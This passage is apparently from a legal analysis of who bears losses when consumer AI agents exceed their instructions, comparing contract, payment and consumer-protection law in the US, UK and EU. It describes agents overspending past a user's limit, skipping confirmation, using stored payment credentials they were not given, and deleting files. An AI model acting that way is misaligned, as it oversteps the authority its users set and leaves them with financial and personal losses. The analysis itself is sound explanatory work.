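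If the airline had known about the limit, the traveller would have a stronger case but would not automatically win. The court cited an English case in which one company miscalculated a claim because it had the wrong date for a ship's unloading. The other company noticed and said nothing, but the settlement was still binding because the date was not one of its terms. An airline could similarly argue that it knew only that the agent was faulty. The traveller's better argument is that they never agreed to the price. A seller who knows that a buyer has miscommunicated a term cannot treat the buyer as having agreed to it. If the airline knew that the traveller would pay at most $400 and wanted to confirm the purchase first, it would know that the $620 order was not the traveller's decision.

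The refund condition might be harder to rely on. In *Smith v Hughes*, an English case from 1871, a racehorse trainer wanted old oats and received new ones. The trainer could not escape the sale just because the farmer knew he believed the oats were old. He could escape only if the farmer also knew that he thought the farmer was promising old oats. Similarly, an airline might know that a traveller hoped for a refundable ticket without knowing that the traveller thought this ticket came with a right to a refund.

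*Quoine* does not bind courts outside Singapore, and it is unclear how its test would apply to AI agents. Astris Law notes that it is difficult to look to the programmer's state of mind when no human set the parameters that produced the output. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* raises the same problem of whose state of mind counts when a company contracts through an AI system whose output varies. This hardly matters if the traveller's agent books through an ordinary website. It would matter if the traveller's agent mentioned the $400 limit while negotiating with the airline's own AI agent, because the airline's software would then have received the information without any employee knowing it.

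### The UNCITRAL model law

In July 2024, the UN's trade law commission, UNCITRAL, adopted the Model Law on Automated Contracting, a template for national legislation published with a guide for lawmakers (UNCITRAL, 2025). The Model Law covers AI systems whose output varies as well as deterministic ones, but has no legal force until a country enacts it.

Under article 7, an automated system's action counts as the action of the person who uses the system for that purpose, unless the parties have agreed on another procedure. An unexpected outcome alone does not change this, so the $620 order would count as the traveller's. According to the guide, the model law does not affect any claim the user may have against the company that provides the system.

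Under the exception in Article 8, which is optional, the airline could not rely on the order if the traveller could not reasonably have expected it and the airline knew, or should have known, that the traveller did not expect it. To show that the order was unexpected, the traveller can point to the $400 limit, while the airline can point to any warnings from the provider that its agent makes mistakes. The guide accepts that such information may be relevant, but also that users may not readily understand it. If the airline saw only a normal order, the second condition is not met and the traveller loses.

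Article 8 would still protect a customer more than *Quoine* does if the merchant had some warning. The mistake would not have to concern a term, and the customer would not have to prove unconscionable conduct. But the exception applies "unless otherwise agreed", so an airline could try to exclude it in its standard terms. The customer would then depend on consumer law's controls on unfair terms.

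Some European academics want to protect consumers further. The European Law Institute, an independent research body, published model rules for consumers' "digital assistants" in May 2025. Article 22 limits how far an assistant's actions count as the consumer's when the assistant deviates from reasonable expectations, according to *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* (2025). A $620 purchase despite a $400 limit looks like such a deviation. At the webinar, Sophia Tang of Wuhan University questioned whether this would be fair to traders. She also doubted that treating assistants as tools really differs from agency law, since the rules give assistants several agent-like features. A European Commission official warned that some provisions could undermine innovation.

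Businesses can arrange similar protection by contract. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) offers terms under which a company does not have to honour its system's "unexpected outcomes". In one version, these include any departure from the parameters the user set. Some versions require the user to notify the other side promptly.

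### How a merchant might know about the limit

The case is clearest when the merchant supplies the agent. A customer who sets a maximum price in a merchant's own buying tool has told the merchant the limit. If the tool then pays more, the merchant would struggle to enforce the purchase under any of these rules.

A customer's agent could also send the merchant the limit, in a message or as part of a digital payment permission. An employee who reads "maximum $400" and processes a $620 order anyway has actual knowledge. If the limit is in a data field that nobody reads, the customer may have to argue that the merchant should have known about it. That is enough under article 8 but not for common-law mistake, though the court in *Quoine* treated deliberately ignoring the obvious as actual knowledge. Rules that depend on knowledge still give merchants a reason to build checkout systems that never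 receive customers' limits.

The airline's knowledge that an AI agent placed the order is probably not enough, since most such orders presumably match what the customer wanted. Forty identical tickets in one passenger's name would be more suspicious. Telling the airline after the purchase is too late, because only what it knew when it made the contract counts.

### Fourteen days to change one's mind

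Consumers in the UK and the EU who buy at a distance, including online, can generally withdraw within 14 days without giving a reason, so for many purchases they do not have to prove anything about knowledge or mistake. The right comes from the Consumer Rights Directive in the EU and from similar 2013 regulations in the UK. The period runs from delivery for goods and from the contract for services. If an agent pays £45 for a shirt despite a £40 limit, the customer can return it for a refund, although they may have to pay the postage.

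The exceptions include many of the things people might ask an agent to book. The right does not cover passenger transport, so the traveller cannot use it to cancel the flight. It also does not cover hotel rooms, rental cars or event tickets for specific dates. Food that spoils quickly is excluded too, so Fowler could not have used the right to return his eggs even if he had lived in London.

An agent may also give up the customer's right to withdraw. Consumers who buy a download can lose this right by expressly agreeing to immediate supply and acknowledging that they will no longer be able to withdraw. Merchants often use a tick box, which an agent can tick. Under the tool rule, the tick probably counts as the customer's, but a customer who never saw the warning could argue that they had not expressly consented.

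The United States has no general equivalent for online purchases, but it has a rule for flights. For bookings made at least a week before departure, the Department of Transportation has long required airlines either to hold a fare for 24 hours without payment or to allow free cancellation within 24 hours. If the agent booked directly with an airline that allows free cancellation, a traveller who notices the $620 charge the same evening can get a full refund, regardless of what they told the agent.

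## Can the customer recover the money from the bank or card issuer?

Banks in the United States, the UK and the EU generally have to refund payments that a customer did not authorise. Whether a customer gets a refund depends mostly on whether they let someone use the card, and much less on what they told that person or agent to do with it. The traveller in the flight example never agreed to pay $620, but if they gave the agent the card, they probably can't use a bank refund to get around the contract with the airline.

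### Debit cards and transfers in the United States

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 covers debit cards and electronic transfers from consumers' bank accounts. The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) implements it through Regulation E. The Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group for retail banks, states in its white paper *Agentic AI Payments* (2026) that a customer who reports an unauthorised transfer within two days of discovering it loses at most $50. The limit rises to $500 for a report within 60 days, and there is no limit after that. The bank has the burden of proving that the customer authorised the transfer.

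US federal regulations, as published on eCFR, define an unauthorised transfer as one that a person other than the consumer initiated without actual authority and from which the consumer received no benefit. The definition excludes transfers by someone to whom the consumer gave the "access device", such as a debit card. Each of these points is uncertain when an AI agent is involved.

According to the text on Lexaris, a legislation database, a "person" is a natural person or an organisation, and an AI agent is neither. If a court treated the agent as the traveller's tool, as contract law generally does, the traveller would count as having made the payment and would have no claim. To recover the money, the traveller would have to argue that the provider, which is an organisation, made the payment through its software. That argument is plausible if the agent runs on the provider's servers and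 the provider's settings caused the failure, but harder to make if the software runs on the traveller's own computer.

The lack of actual authority is easier to show, because a copy of the conversation would prove that the agent met none of the traveller's conditions.

A traveller who takes the flight has clearly received a benefit. One who leaves a non-refundable ticket unused has a better case for having received none, although the bank could reply that a seat on the right flight was worth something when the agent bought it. Courts have sometimes accepted quite indirect benefits. The Consumer Bankers Association cites a 2001 Connecticut credit card case in which a cardholder received $25 a month for letting someone else be a secondary user of his account. Because of that payment, he could not claim unauthorised use, even if a stranger had run up the charges.

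The exception for access devices is the main obstacle. The CFPB's official interpretation of the rule, *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions*, lists debit cards, PINs and other means of starting a transfer as access devices. Under the comment, a consumer who gives a card to a family member or co-worker with permission to make transfers is "fully liable" if that person exceeds the permission, unless the consumer had told the bank that the person's transfers were no longer authorised. If the provider counts as the person who made the $620 payment, it is also the person the traveller gave the card to. The traveller therefore loses under either theory of who paid, and the $400 limit makes no difference.

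The burden of proof does not help the customer much either. A bank cannot see the customer's conversation with the agent, but it only has to show that the customer handed over the card, and a customer who honestly explains what went wrong will usually admit this in the complaint. Congress also wrote the exception into the Act, so the CFPB could clarify how it applies to software but could not delete it.

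Some customers may still avoid the exception:

- The customer may never have given the agent an access device. A shopping agent could find and use a stored card number, much as the PocketOS agent did with an access token. Fowler's case is less clear, because the store logins he gave Operator could trigger payments and may count as a means of starting a transfer.
- A criminal may have obtained the card details through fraud or robbery. The CFPB counts the criminal's transfers as unauthorised. An agent's honest mistake involves neither.
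- The customer may have told the bank that the agent's transfers were no longer authorised. On its wording, this rule does not let customers register a $400 limit in advance. It does protect them against a second unwanted purchase, so it is worth telling the bank immediately after the first.

Regulation E also requires banks to correct errors in transfers, but a bank that paid the airline the amount requested has not made an error.

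### Credit cards

Credit cards fall under the Truth in Lending Act and the CFPB's Regulation Z. Under the regulation's *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions*, a cardholder owes at most $50 for unauthorised use, however late they report it. *Credit Card Liability Limits, How Card Issuers Are the Big Loser*, an article for card issuers from the trade body America's Credit Unions, describes these protections as "much more expansive" than those of Regulation E.

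The credit card rules are not obviously more generous to the traveller. Use of a credit card is unauthorised only if the user had no actual, implied or apparent authority, and the CFPB's comments repeat the debit card rule about family members and co-workers who exceed their permission. A cardholder who lets an agent use the card and regrets the result is therefore in much the same position as a debit card customer.

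For debit cards, the exception is part of the statute and applies whenever the consumer gave someone the card. For credit cards, it appears only in the comments, as an example of implied or apparent authority, and the CFPB lets state law determine whether such authority exists. A traveller who paid by credit card could therefore argue that software cannot have apparent authority if the airline did not know that an agent was involved. The Consumer Bankers Association considers it "at best, unclear" how a court would apply this test to an AI agent.

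Regulation Z is clearly better for customers whose agent used a credit card they never gave it. If someone without authority orders goods online using only the details printed on a card, the cardholder owes nothing, not even the $50 maximum that an issuer can otherwise charge for unauthorized use.

Credit card customers can also dispute a billing error without showing that the card use was unauthorised. They must do so in writing within 60 days of the first statement that shows the error, and they can withhold the disputed amount while the issuer investigates. Billing errors include charges for goods or services that the customer did not accept or that the merchant did not deliver as agreed. If an airline delivers the ticket that an AI agent ordered, the traveller would have to argue that an agent acting against instructions could not accept it for them.

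The other right lets cardholders raise with the card issuer some of the claims they have against a merchant. They must first try to resolve the dispute with the merchant. The purchase must normally exceed $50 and have taken place in the cardholder's home state or within 100 miles of their address, a test that is hard to apply to an online order. Cardholders can withhold only what they have not yet paid. If the airline has done nothing wrong, the traveller has no claim to raise. But if the traveller had set the $400 limit in the airline's own booking tool, the airline would be at fault, and whether the traveller has to go to court to get the money back could depend on the type of card.

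The table applies these rules to variations of the flight example, assuming that the traveller does not use the ticket.

| What happened | Debit card | Credit card |
|---|---|---|
| The traveller gave the agent the card, and it ignored the $400 limit | The traveller almost certainly bears the loss | The traveller probably bears the loss, but can contest apparent authority |
| The agent found and used a card that the traveller had not given it | Refund, less $50 or more if the traveller reports late, if the provider counts as the payer | Full refund, if the provider counts as the user |
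| The airline's own booking tool ignored the limit | Dispute with the airline, with no federal right to withhold payment | The traveller may be able to withhold what is still unpaid |
| The traveller had already told the bank to stop accepting the agent's payments | Refund, if the provider counts as the payer | Refund, if the provider counts as the user |

Card networks such as Visa and Mastercard go beyond federal law by promising that cardholders will pay nothing for unauthorised transactions, but these promises also depend on what "unauthorised" means. Wells Fargo, for instance, offers zero liability for "promptly reported unauthorized card transactions". The networks also let banks reverse debit and credit card payments for other reasons, such as undelivered goods. A merchant that correctly filled the agent's order has a good defence to most of these claims.

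A customer who doesn't specify a payment method could lose legal protections because the agent chose one with slightly lower fees. The Consumer Bankers Association warns that agents looking for lower fees may pay with stablecoins, which are cryptocurrencies pegged to a currency such as the dollar, or through other new systems that Regulation E may not cover. The trade group's members earn money from cards, so they have an interest in making the alternatives look risky.

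### Authorisation in the UK and the EU

In the UK and the EU, a payment is authorised if the customer consented to it in the form agreed with their bank. This rule comes from the EU's second Payment Services Directive, which the UK implemented in its Payment Services Regulations 2017. If the customer did not consent, the bank must normally refund the payment by the end of the next business day. The customer has up to 13 months to report the payment. If someone used a lost or stolen card, the customer may have to bear up to £35 of the loss in the UK or €50 in the EU.

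These laws have no direct equivalent of the American exception for access devices, so the traveller can more easily argue that consent to pay up to $400 is not consent to pay $620. The bank's record that someone used the card is also not necessarily enough to prove consent. But the traveller and the bank agreed on a procedure for giving consent, and a limit typed into a conversation with an AI agent is not part of it. If the agent followed that procedure using details the traveller supplied, a court could well find that the traveller consented through the agent.

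European customers are more likely to catch the mistake before they pay. Banks must generally check online payments with two independent factors, such as a phone and a fingerprint, and link the approval to a specific amount and payee. A traveller whose banking app shows "$620" and the airline's name therefore gets the confirmation step that the agent skipped. If they approve the payment without reading the message, they have still authorised it. Small and low-risk payments, among others, can be exempt, so some purchases go through without any message. A customer who gives the agent the codes to approve payments by itself removes this safeguard. They may also lose the right to a refund, because customers who deliberately or very carelessly fail to protect their security details can be liable for the full loss.

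A less familiar rule lets customers recover some payments that they did authorise. The customer can claim a refund within eight weeks if the payment was initiated through the merchant, as card payments usually are, the authorisation did not specify the exact amount, and the amount was more than the customer could reasonably have expected. The rule suits cases such as an unexpectedly high car-rental bill. The traveller could argue that they authorised only "up to $400", but the airline and the bank would reply that the order was for $620. The result again depends on whether the agent's order counts as the traveller's.

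Since October 2024, UK banks have also had to reimburse up to £85,000 to most victims of authorised push payment fraud, in which a criminal tricks someone into sending a bank transfer. This scheme does not fit the flight example, because the traveller paid by card and nobody deceived anyone. It fits only slightly better if a fake website tricks an agent into transferring money to a criminal, because the scheme covers deception of the consumer and the criminal deceived only the software. EU negotiators agreed in November 2025 to give refunds to customers deceived by fraudsters posing as their bank, but those refunds do not fit an agent's mistake either.

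UK credit card customers may have a stronger claim against the card issuer over the agent than over the ticket. Under section 75 of the Consumer Credit Act 1974, the issuer shares the supplier's liability for breach of contract or misrepresentation if the item cost more than £100 and no more than £30,000. The airline did not breach its contract, but the agent's provider may have. If it did, a customer who paid £200 by credit card for a year's subscription could claim against the issuer, potentially for the wasted $620 as well as the subscription. A £20 monthly subscription would probably cost too little to qualify.

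### The banks shut agents out

In October 2026, the US banks JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup and Bank of America and the brokerage Charles Schwab all said within one week that outside AI agents could not move customers' money, according to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026). Authorised services could still read account balances. Meta had launched Muse, a personal AI assistant, the month before, and CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* reported that banks had detected such agents operating in customers' accounts. Schwab was blocking Muse dozens of times a week.

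The banks' stated reasons for restricting AI agents are safety and liability. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) reports that Bank of America wants to settle who is liable for payments that AI authorises before it relaxes its restrictions. The bank believes that a human should approve money leaving an account, and worries that customers may be unable to trace funds an agent has moved. JPMorgan cited the risk of "rogue agents", possibly in the thousands. These concerns are reasonable, since customers will call their bank first when something goes wrong.

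The banks would also have a financial reason to exclude agents even if agents never made a mistake. US checking accounts pay 0.1% interest on average, and an agent could automatically move idle cash to accounts that pay 3.3% to 5%. Albu cites an estimate by the chief economist of Apollo, an investment firm, that paying 3% on non-interest-bearing deposits would cost JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo $47 billion a year, close to half of their combined earnings. JPMorgan is building its own tool for moving idle cash, according to PYMNTS.

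The blocks would not have prevented the $620 purchase. They stop an agent from logging in to a bank account and sending money, but an agent with a card number can still enter it on an airline's website. Some merchants have their own restrictions. The Korea Daily's *AI Banking Liability* (2026) reports that Amazon has blocked purchases through Muse and that United Airlines said it would limit ticket purchases by AI.

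### New terms that put losses on customers

Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026) announced new terms that took effect on 24 November. If a customer uses a third-party AI tool to access accounts or services, the tool's requests "may be treated as if they came directly from you". The bank may also block such tools. Under the agreement's stronger wording, quoted in *Wells Fargo's New Rule* (Faisal, 2026), an agent's instructions are "deemed to have been initiated and authorized directly by you, without further verification". According to The Korea Daily, this applies even if the agent misinterprets its instructions or exceeds its limits, except where consumer protection statutes provide otherwise.

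The version of Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2026) that took effect in May already made customers responsible for all of their human delegates' actions, "including those you did not want or intend", unless the law prohibits this. The November terms apply a similar rule to software, which a customer cannot sue as they could a dishonest person.

Citibank changed its terms in the same month. The bank now treats everything an agent does as the customer's own act, even if someone has hacked the agent, according to a Korean news report, *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다* (송, 2026). PNC and Citizens made similar changes. Citibank's previous *Terms & Conditions* for online banking already treated any access with valid codes as authorised and prohibited customers from sharing the codes with anyone. Colliander (2026), in *Bankerna*, points out that the banks are tightening their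 terms while building their own AI assistants.

These terms probably change little for a customer whose agent overspends, because Regulation E already makes that customer liable. They could matter more when a criminal takes over an agent. The criminal's transfers would normally be unauthorised, and the terms cannot remove the customer's protection against them, because the Electronic Fund Transfer Act invalidates any agreement to waive the rights it grants. A bank could still use the terms to discourage customers from claiming. The Wells Fargo agreement also sends most disputes to private arbitration and excludes class actions, so few customers are likely to challenge it in court. Customers in the UK or the EU could also challenge such terms under unfair-terms law.

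The new Wells Fargo terms may also not apply to the flight example, because they govern online and mobile banking, and the traveller's agent used a card on an airline's website. The card agreement may be more relevant. A card agreement published by Citibank makes cardholders pay for transactions by other people they let use the account, "even if you did not intend to be responsible for those Transactions". Because it refers to "people", it is again unclear whether software counts.

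Regulators have started to examine whether the banks' new liability terms are unfair to customers, according to PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026), from 7 December. A day later, PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reported that California was examining whether major banks were unfairly shifting losses to customers who let agents access their accounts. The inquiry was not a finding that any bank had broken the law. In October, according to Albu, regulators had privately welcomed the banks' restrictions on access, while officials thought the law on authorisation and liability might need clarification. Welcoming the restrictions is consistent with questioning the terms, because blocking an agent prevents losses, while the terms only determine who bears them.

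Others want the companies that make agents to pay. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports that a New York enforcement attorney told a banking conference in November that AI providers should bear the losses when their software exceeds its instructions. PNC's chief executive, Bill Demchak, agrees that AI developers should be responsible. The argument is that the provider can test the agent, limit what it does and see how often it fails, while the bank sees only a payment with valid details. This view is compatible with the banks' terms, which settle only whether the bank or the customer pays first. Under the current rules, a customer would have to pay the $620 and then try to recover it from the provider, whose contract may limit the claim.

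### Signed mandates and spending limits

Banks and technology companies are also developing ways to record what the customer allowed. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, uses mandates, which are digital permissions signed with a cryptographic key. The signature shows which key was used to sign the permission and that nobody has altered it since.

If the customer is present, the agent assembles an order and the customer signs a mandate for those exact items at that price. The traveller would see a non-refundable ticket for $620 and could refuse to sign. If the customer will be away, they sign a mandate in advance with conditions such as a maximum price, and the agent may complete only purchases that meet them. The card network and the bank receive a further mandate, which records that an agent was involved and whether the customer was present.

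Visa and Mastercard have developed a related approach that uses tokens, which are substitute card numbers issued for a particular use. A token can be restricted to one agent and carry a spending limit, which would enforce the traveller's price limit just as a cap on the card would.

A signed $400 mandate would also improve the traveller's legal position if the payment still went through. It could give the airline notice of the limit. In a claim against the bank, it would prove that the agent had no actual authority to spend $620, but under Regulation E this is not enough if the traveller gave the agent an unrestricted card. A restricted token is more useful because the traveller could argue that they had only handed over the means to spend $400, and that the bank or network was at fault for approving more. No court appears to have decided this point.

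A spending limit covers only part of what customers ask for. An agent that buys a $380 ticket can stay within the limit and still disregard the customer's instructions to choose a refundable fare and to ask before buying. A mandate can include a refund condition, but somebody has to check it against the airline's fare rules, which is much harder for software than comparing two prices.

Mandates also prove only what the customer signed. Suppose the traveller types "at most $400" and the agent prepares a mandate for $700. If the traveller signs it without reading it, the airline and the bank have excellent evidence that the traveller authorised the $620 purchase. The original instruction is recorded in the conversation, and the provider may hold the only complete copy.

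## What does the provider owe the customer, and can its terms disclaim it?

A customer who must honour the $620 booking and cannot get the money back from the bank still has a contract with the agent's provider. In the United States, the provider can use that contract to disclaim most of what it would otherwise owe. In the UK and the EU, consumer law overrides many such disclaimers, and providers offer European customers better terms.

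### What the terms contain

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), last updated on 13 November, now include rules specifically for agents. Users are responsible for their agents' actions, including purchases. They must set clear instructions and appropriate limits, supervise the agent, monitor their accounts and promptly raise any errors with the bank or payment provider. The traveller did set clear limits, but under these rules they would have to go back to their bank, which probably treats the payment as authorised.

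The rules do not expressly release OpenAI from liability when an agent disregards a limit. "Responsible" could mean only that the user must honour the agent's deals with merchants, and courts often interpret unclear standard terms against the company that wrote them. However, OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), the general contract for customers outside Europe, protects the company more broadly. Under this contract, OpenAI supplies its services "as is", without promises about their quality, and limits the damages it will pay.

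Under Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), American customers acknowledge that the agent's actions may not "operate as you intended". Microsoft (2025) makes users of its Copilot assistant "solely responsible" for the actions they request and any consequences. In *Express disclaimer* (April 2026), Loyal Agents, a project that wants AI agents to owe their users duties of loyalty, compared the consumer terms for Claude, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. It found that all four shift the risk to the user, and that paying for a subscription does not materially change this.

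The table shows the terms for customers in the United States. Google's are those in force at the time of the April comparison.

| Provider and date of terms | Errors | Responsibility for the agent's actions | "As is" supply | Cap on liability | Disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 1 January 2026, with agent rules of 13 November 2026 | Output may be inaccurate, and the service may contain errors | User, including for purchases | Yes | 12 months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | Arbitration, with a 30-day opt-out, or small claims court |
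| Anthropic, 8 October 2025 | Actions may contain errors or not work as intended | User | Yes | Six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | Courts in San Francisco |
| Google, 22 May 2024 | A separate Gemini notice warns of inaccuracy | User, for activity on the account | Yes | 12 months' fees or $200, whichever is greater | Courts in Santa Clara County, California |
| Microsoft Copilot, 24 October 2025 | Copilot may make mistakes or not work as intended | User, "solely" | No warranty of any kind | In a separate services agreement | Arbitration |

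The Copilot terms describe the product as "for entertainment purposes only". Microsoft considers that line outdated, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft dismisses a trending Bing-era disclaimer*. The line fits poorly with the rest of the terms, which include rules for shopping through Copilot and for tasks it carries out automatically. Microsoft (2026) updated its separate services agreement, effective 30 September.

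### Caps and courts

The caps depend on how much the customer has recently paid the provider. On a plan that costs $20 a month, OpenAI's cap reaches $240 after a year, while Anthropic's reaches $120 after six months. Someone who joined last month or uses a free plan could claim at most $100 from either company. A $220 overpayment might fit under OpenAI's cap, but a wasted $620 fare would exceed it.

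The customer can recover even these amounts only if the provider is liable for that kind of loss. OpenAI's terms exclude liability for consequential losses and lost data, and Anthropic's exclude even direct losses. A consequential loss is a loss that a defect causes beyond the lower value of the defective thing itself. The traveller bought a subscription from the provider, so the wasted fare is probably a consequential loss. If the terms exclude it, the traveller can recover at most the difference in value between the agent the provider promised and the one it delivered, which is unlikely to exceed the subscription fee.

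OpenAI's American customers must take most disputes to private arbitration unless they opt out within 30 days of creating an account. They also cannot join class actions. The US Supreme Court upheld class-action waivers of this kind in *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), even where state law had treated them as unfair. A customer with a $620 claim can still use a small claims court, which is likely to be the cheapest option. Arbitration takes place by video if possible. If 25 or more customers with the same lawyers bring similar claims, one arbitrator hears up to 50 of them together.

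Anthropic's terms have no arbitration clause, but they require American customers to sue in San Francisco. Compared with arbitration, this is worse for a single traveller in Ohio, who could easily spend more than $620 on the case, but better for a large group of customers with the same complaint, who can try to bring a class action.

### Warranties in the United States

A warranty is a promise about a product that the buyer can enforce without proving that the seller was careless. Article 2 of the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC), which nearly every state has adopted, sets the rules for sales of goods.

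Under section 2-313, a seller gives an express warranty by stating a fact about the goods, making a promise about them, describing them or showing a sample, if this becomes part of the "basis of the bargain". The seller need not use the word "warranty" or intend to give one. A demonstration video in which an agent stops at the checkout and waits for approval could create an express warranty. Calling the agent "the smartest way to shop" would not, because that is only praise.

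The UCC adds two implied warranties, which apply even if the seller promises nothing. Under section 2-314, goods from a merchant who regularly sells such goods must be fit for their ordinary purpose, and an agent's ordinary purpose is arguably to follow instructions. Under section 2-315, goods must also suit the buyer's particular purpose if the seller has reason to know about it and the buyer is relying on the seller's expertise. This second warranty does not help the traveller much, because it depends on what the seller had reason to know at the time of the sale, and the traveller typed the $400 limit after subscribing.

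Section 2-316 lets sellers disclaim both implied warranties. A written disclaimer must be conspicuous, and one that covers fitness for ordinary purposes must mention "merchantability". The words "as is" are usually also enough. Anthropic tells customers that it writes its disclaimers in capitals to make sure they see them, and capitals are also the usual way to make a disclaimer conspicuous.

Express warranties are harder to disclaim. If a seller makes a specific promise and then denies giving any warranties, the denial has no effect to the extent that the two conflict. But under the parol evidence rule, a buyer generally cannot use earlier statements to contradict a written contract that the parties intended to be final. The OpenAI and Anthropic terms both state that they are the entire agreement. A provider could therefore argue that a promise in an advertisement never became part of the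 contract.

A seller that cannot avoid a warranty may still limit the remedy. Under section 2-719 of the UCC, a contract may restrict the buyer to a repair or refund, but if that remedy "fails of its essential purpose", the buyer regains the ordinary remedies. The contract may also exclude consequential losses unless this would be unconscionable, meaning grossly unfair. For consumer goods, an exclusion that covers personal injury is presumed unconscionable. The traveller lost only money, so this presumption does not apply.

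These rules apply to goods, which the UCC defines as movable things. Courts have often treated software on a disk as goods, but they have been more reluctant to do so with software that customers only use over the internet, because the customer receives nothing movable. A program the photo owner installed on their own computer is closer to goods than an agent that runs on the provider's servers. If the agent is a service, the provider's specific promises can still bind it under ordinary contract law, but most states do not imply a warranty of merchantability. Some courts require reasonable care in performing a service, but a contract can often disclaim that duty too.

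The Magnuson-Moss Warranty Act of 1975 restricts warranty disclaimers. A company that gives a written warranty on a consumer product cannot disclaim the implied warranties entirely, and a customer who wins may recover legal fees. However, the Act does not require a company to give a written warranty, and it defines a consumer product as tangible property, which excludes online subscriptions. A phone or smart speaker with a built-in agent qualifies, but the manufacturer's written warranty may cover only the hardware.

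In the flight example, an American customer could probably recover little or nothing under warranty law unless the provider had made a specific promise that remained enforceable despite its terms. The photo owner's position is worse because OpenAI's terms expressly exclude liability for lost data, and the photos have almost no market value on which to base damages.

A less tested argument relies on agency law, which requires an agent, whether a person or a company, to obey lawful instructions. Loyal Agents found that OpenAI's business contract denies that OpenAI is the customer's agent, but found no such denial in the four sets of consumer terms. The traveller could argue that the provider itself agreed to act for them through its software and so had to obey their instructions. The provider would reply that it only supplied a tool, which is how contract law generally treats the software.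 A court would also have to reconcile the traveller's argument with terms that make the user responsible for the AI agent's actions.

### The Consumer Rights Act in the UK

The UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015 has separate rules for services and for digital content, meaning data produced and supplied in digital form. An AI agent resembles both, since the customer receives software or its output and the provider also performs a task. A single contract can include both, and each set of rules then applies to its own part.

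Digital content that the customer pays for must be of satisfactory quality, fit for any particular purpose the customer made known before the contract, and as described. Its quality is satisfactory if it meets the standard a reasonable person would expect given the description, the price and other circumstances, including advertising. As in the United States, the $400 limit does not count as a particular purpose, because the traveller set it after the contract was made. The traveller can argue instead that an agent of satisfactory quality does not spend $620 when told to spend at most $400.

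The provider would argue that one mistake does not make software unsatisfactory. In its notes to the Act, the UK government accepts that people may expect minor bugs in complex software. But a $220 overpayment is not minor, and the agent also failed to ask for approval. The traveller has a strong case if the agent regularly ignores price limits, but if this was one failure in 10,000 purchases, a court could reasonably decide either way.

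A provider of services must use reasonable care and skill. The traveller would need to show that a careful provider would have prevented the payment, for instance with ordinary code that blocks the checkout until the user approves. A customer on a free plan may also be owed reasonable care and skill if there is a contract, even though the rules on the quality of digital content generally apply only when the customer pays.

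The Act's remedies include repairing the digital content, performing the service again and reducing the price. None of these would return the fare, so the traveller would also claim damages for the foreseeable loss, whether that is the overpayment or the whole fare.

A contract for paid digital content cannot exclude or restrict the customer's rights to quality, fitness and description. A contract for services cannot exclude the duty of care, and any cap on liability must at least let the customer recover the price where appropriate. A higher cap is allowed if it is fair. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) for the UK caps liability at £100 or six months' fees, but for paying subscribers the cap does not apply to the rights to quality, fitness and description. Anthropic also accepts responsibility, up to the same cap, for foreseeable losses from its negligence or breach of contract.

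The photo owner has a more specific right. If digital content damages a customer's device or other digital content, and reasonable care and skill would have prevented the damage, the provider must repair it or pay compensation. This also covers free software supplied under a contract. However, the Act's definition of digital content refers to data that someone has "supplied", and the family took the photos itself. A provider could argue that the photos fall outside the definition, but a court would probably not want to exclude personal files for that reason.

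The photos would still be hard to value. English courts seldom award damages for distress after a breach of contract unless an important purpose of the contract was pleasure or peace of mind. In *Diesen v Samson*, a Scottish case from 1971, a bride received £30 for distress after the photographer missed her wedding. Her contract was for photographs to enjoy, whereas the photo owner only wanted more disk space.

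### The Digital Content Directive in the EU

In the EU, an agent doesn't have to be classified as a product or a service, because the Digital Content Directive (2019/770), which has applied since 2022, covers both digital content and digital services, including services that process a customer's data online. It also covers many free plans, because customers can qualify by providing personal data that the company uses for more than supplying the service. OpenAI and Anthropic may both use conversations to train their models unless the customer opts out, so their free users have a good argument that they qualify.

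An agent must conform to its contract, including the description and any particular purpose that the provider accepted. It must also be fit for the purposes for which people normally use such services, and have the features and performance they can reasonably expect. Public statements, especially advertising, help determine what is reasonable.

A provider can depart from these ordinary expectations only if it specifically tells the customer which characteristic is different and the customer expressly and separately accepts the difference. A sentence in the general terms warning that actions may not work as intended is unlikely to be enough. The provider would be more likely to succeed if it asked the customer to tick a separate box next to a statement such as "This agent may exceed your spending limit", but this would probably put some customers off.

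Under the directive, the provider of a continuous service such as a subscription must also prove that the agent conformed during the period of supply. The customer must cooperate in checking whether their own equipment caused the problem. Placing the burden of proof on the provider suits the flight example, since the provider often holds the most complete records.

The provider must also supply the updates needed to keep the service in conformity. A provider that learns its agent sometimes skips confirmations may therefore have to fix the fault for existing customers as well as in the next version it sells. Google (2026) clarified its obligation to make legally required updates when it revised its terms for the European Economic Area (EEA) in July.

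The traveller can ask the provider to fix the agent, and may be able to reduce the price or end the contract if the provider does not. As in the UK, these remedies do not cover the fare or restore deleted photos. The directive leaves damages to national law. In Germany, for example, a company that breaches a contract generally owes damages unless it shows it was not at fault.

### The fairness test

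The UK and the EU also test standard terms for fairness, under rules from a 1993 directive. A term does not bind a consumer if, contrary to good faith, it causes a significant imbalance between the parties to the consumer's disadvantage. Courts ask whether a company dealing fairly with the customer could reasonably assume the customer would have agreed to the term in an individual negotiation. Courts do not assess the price or the main subject of the contract for fairness if the company states them clearly and, in the UK, prominently.

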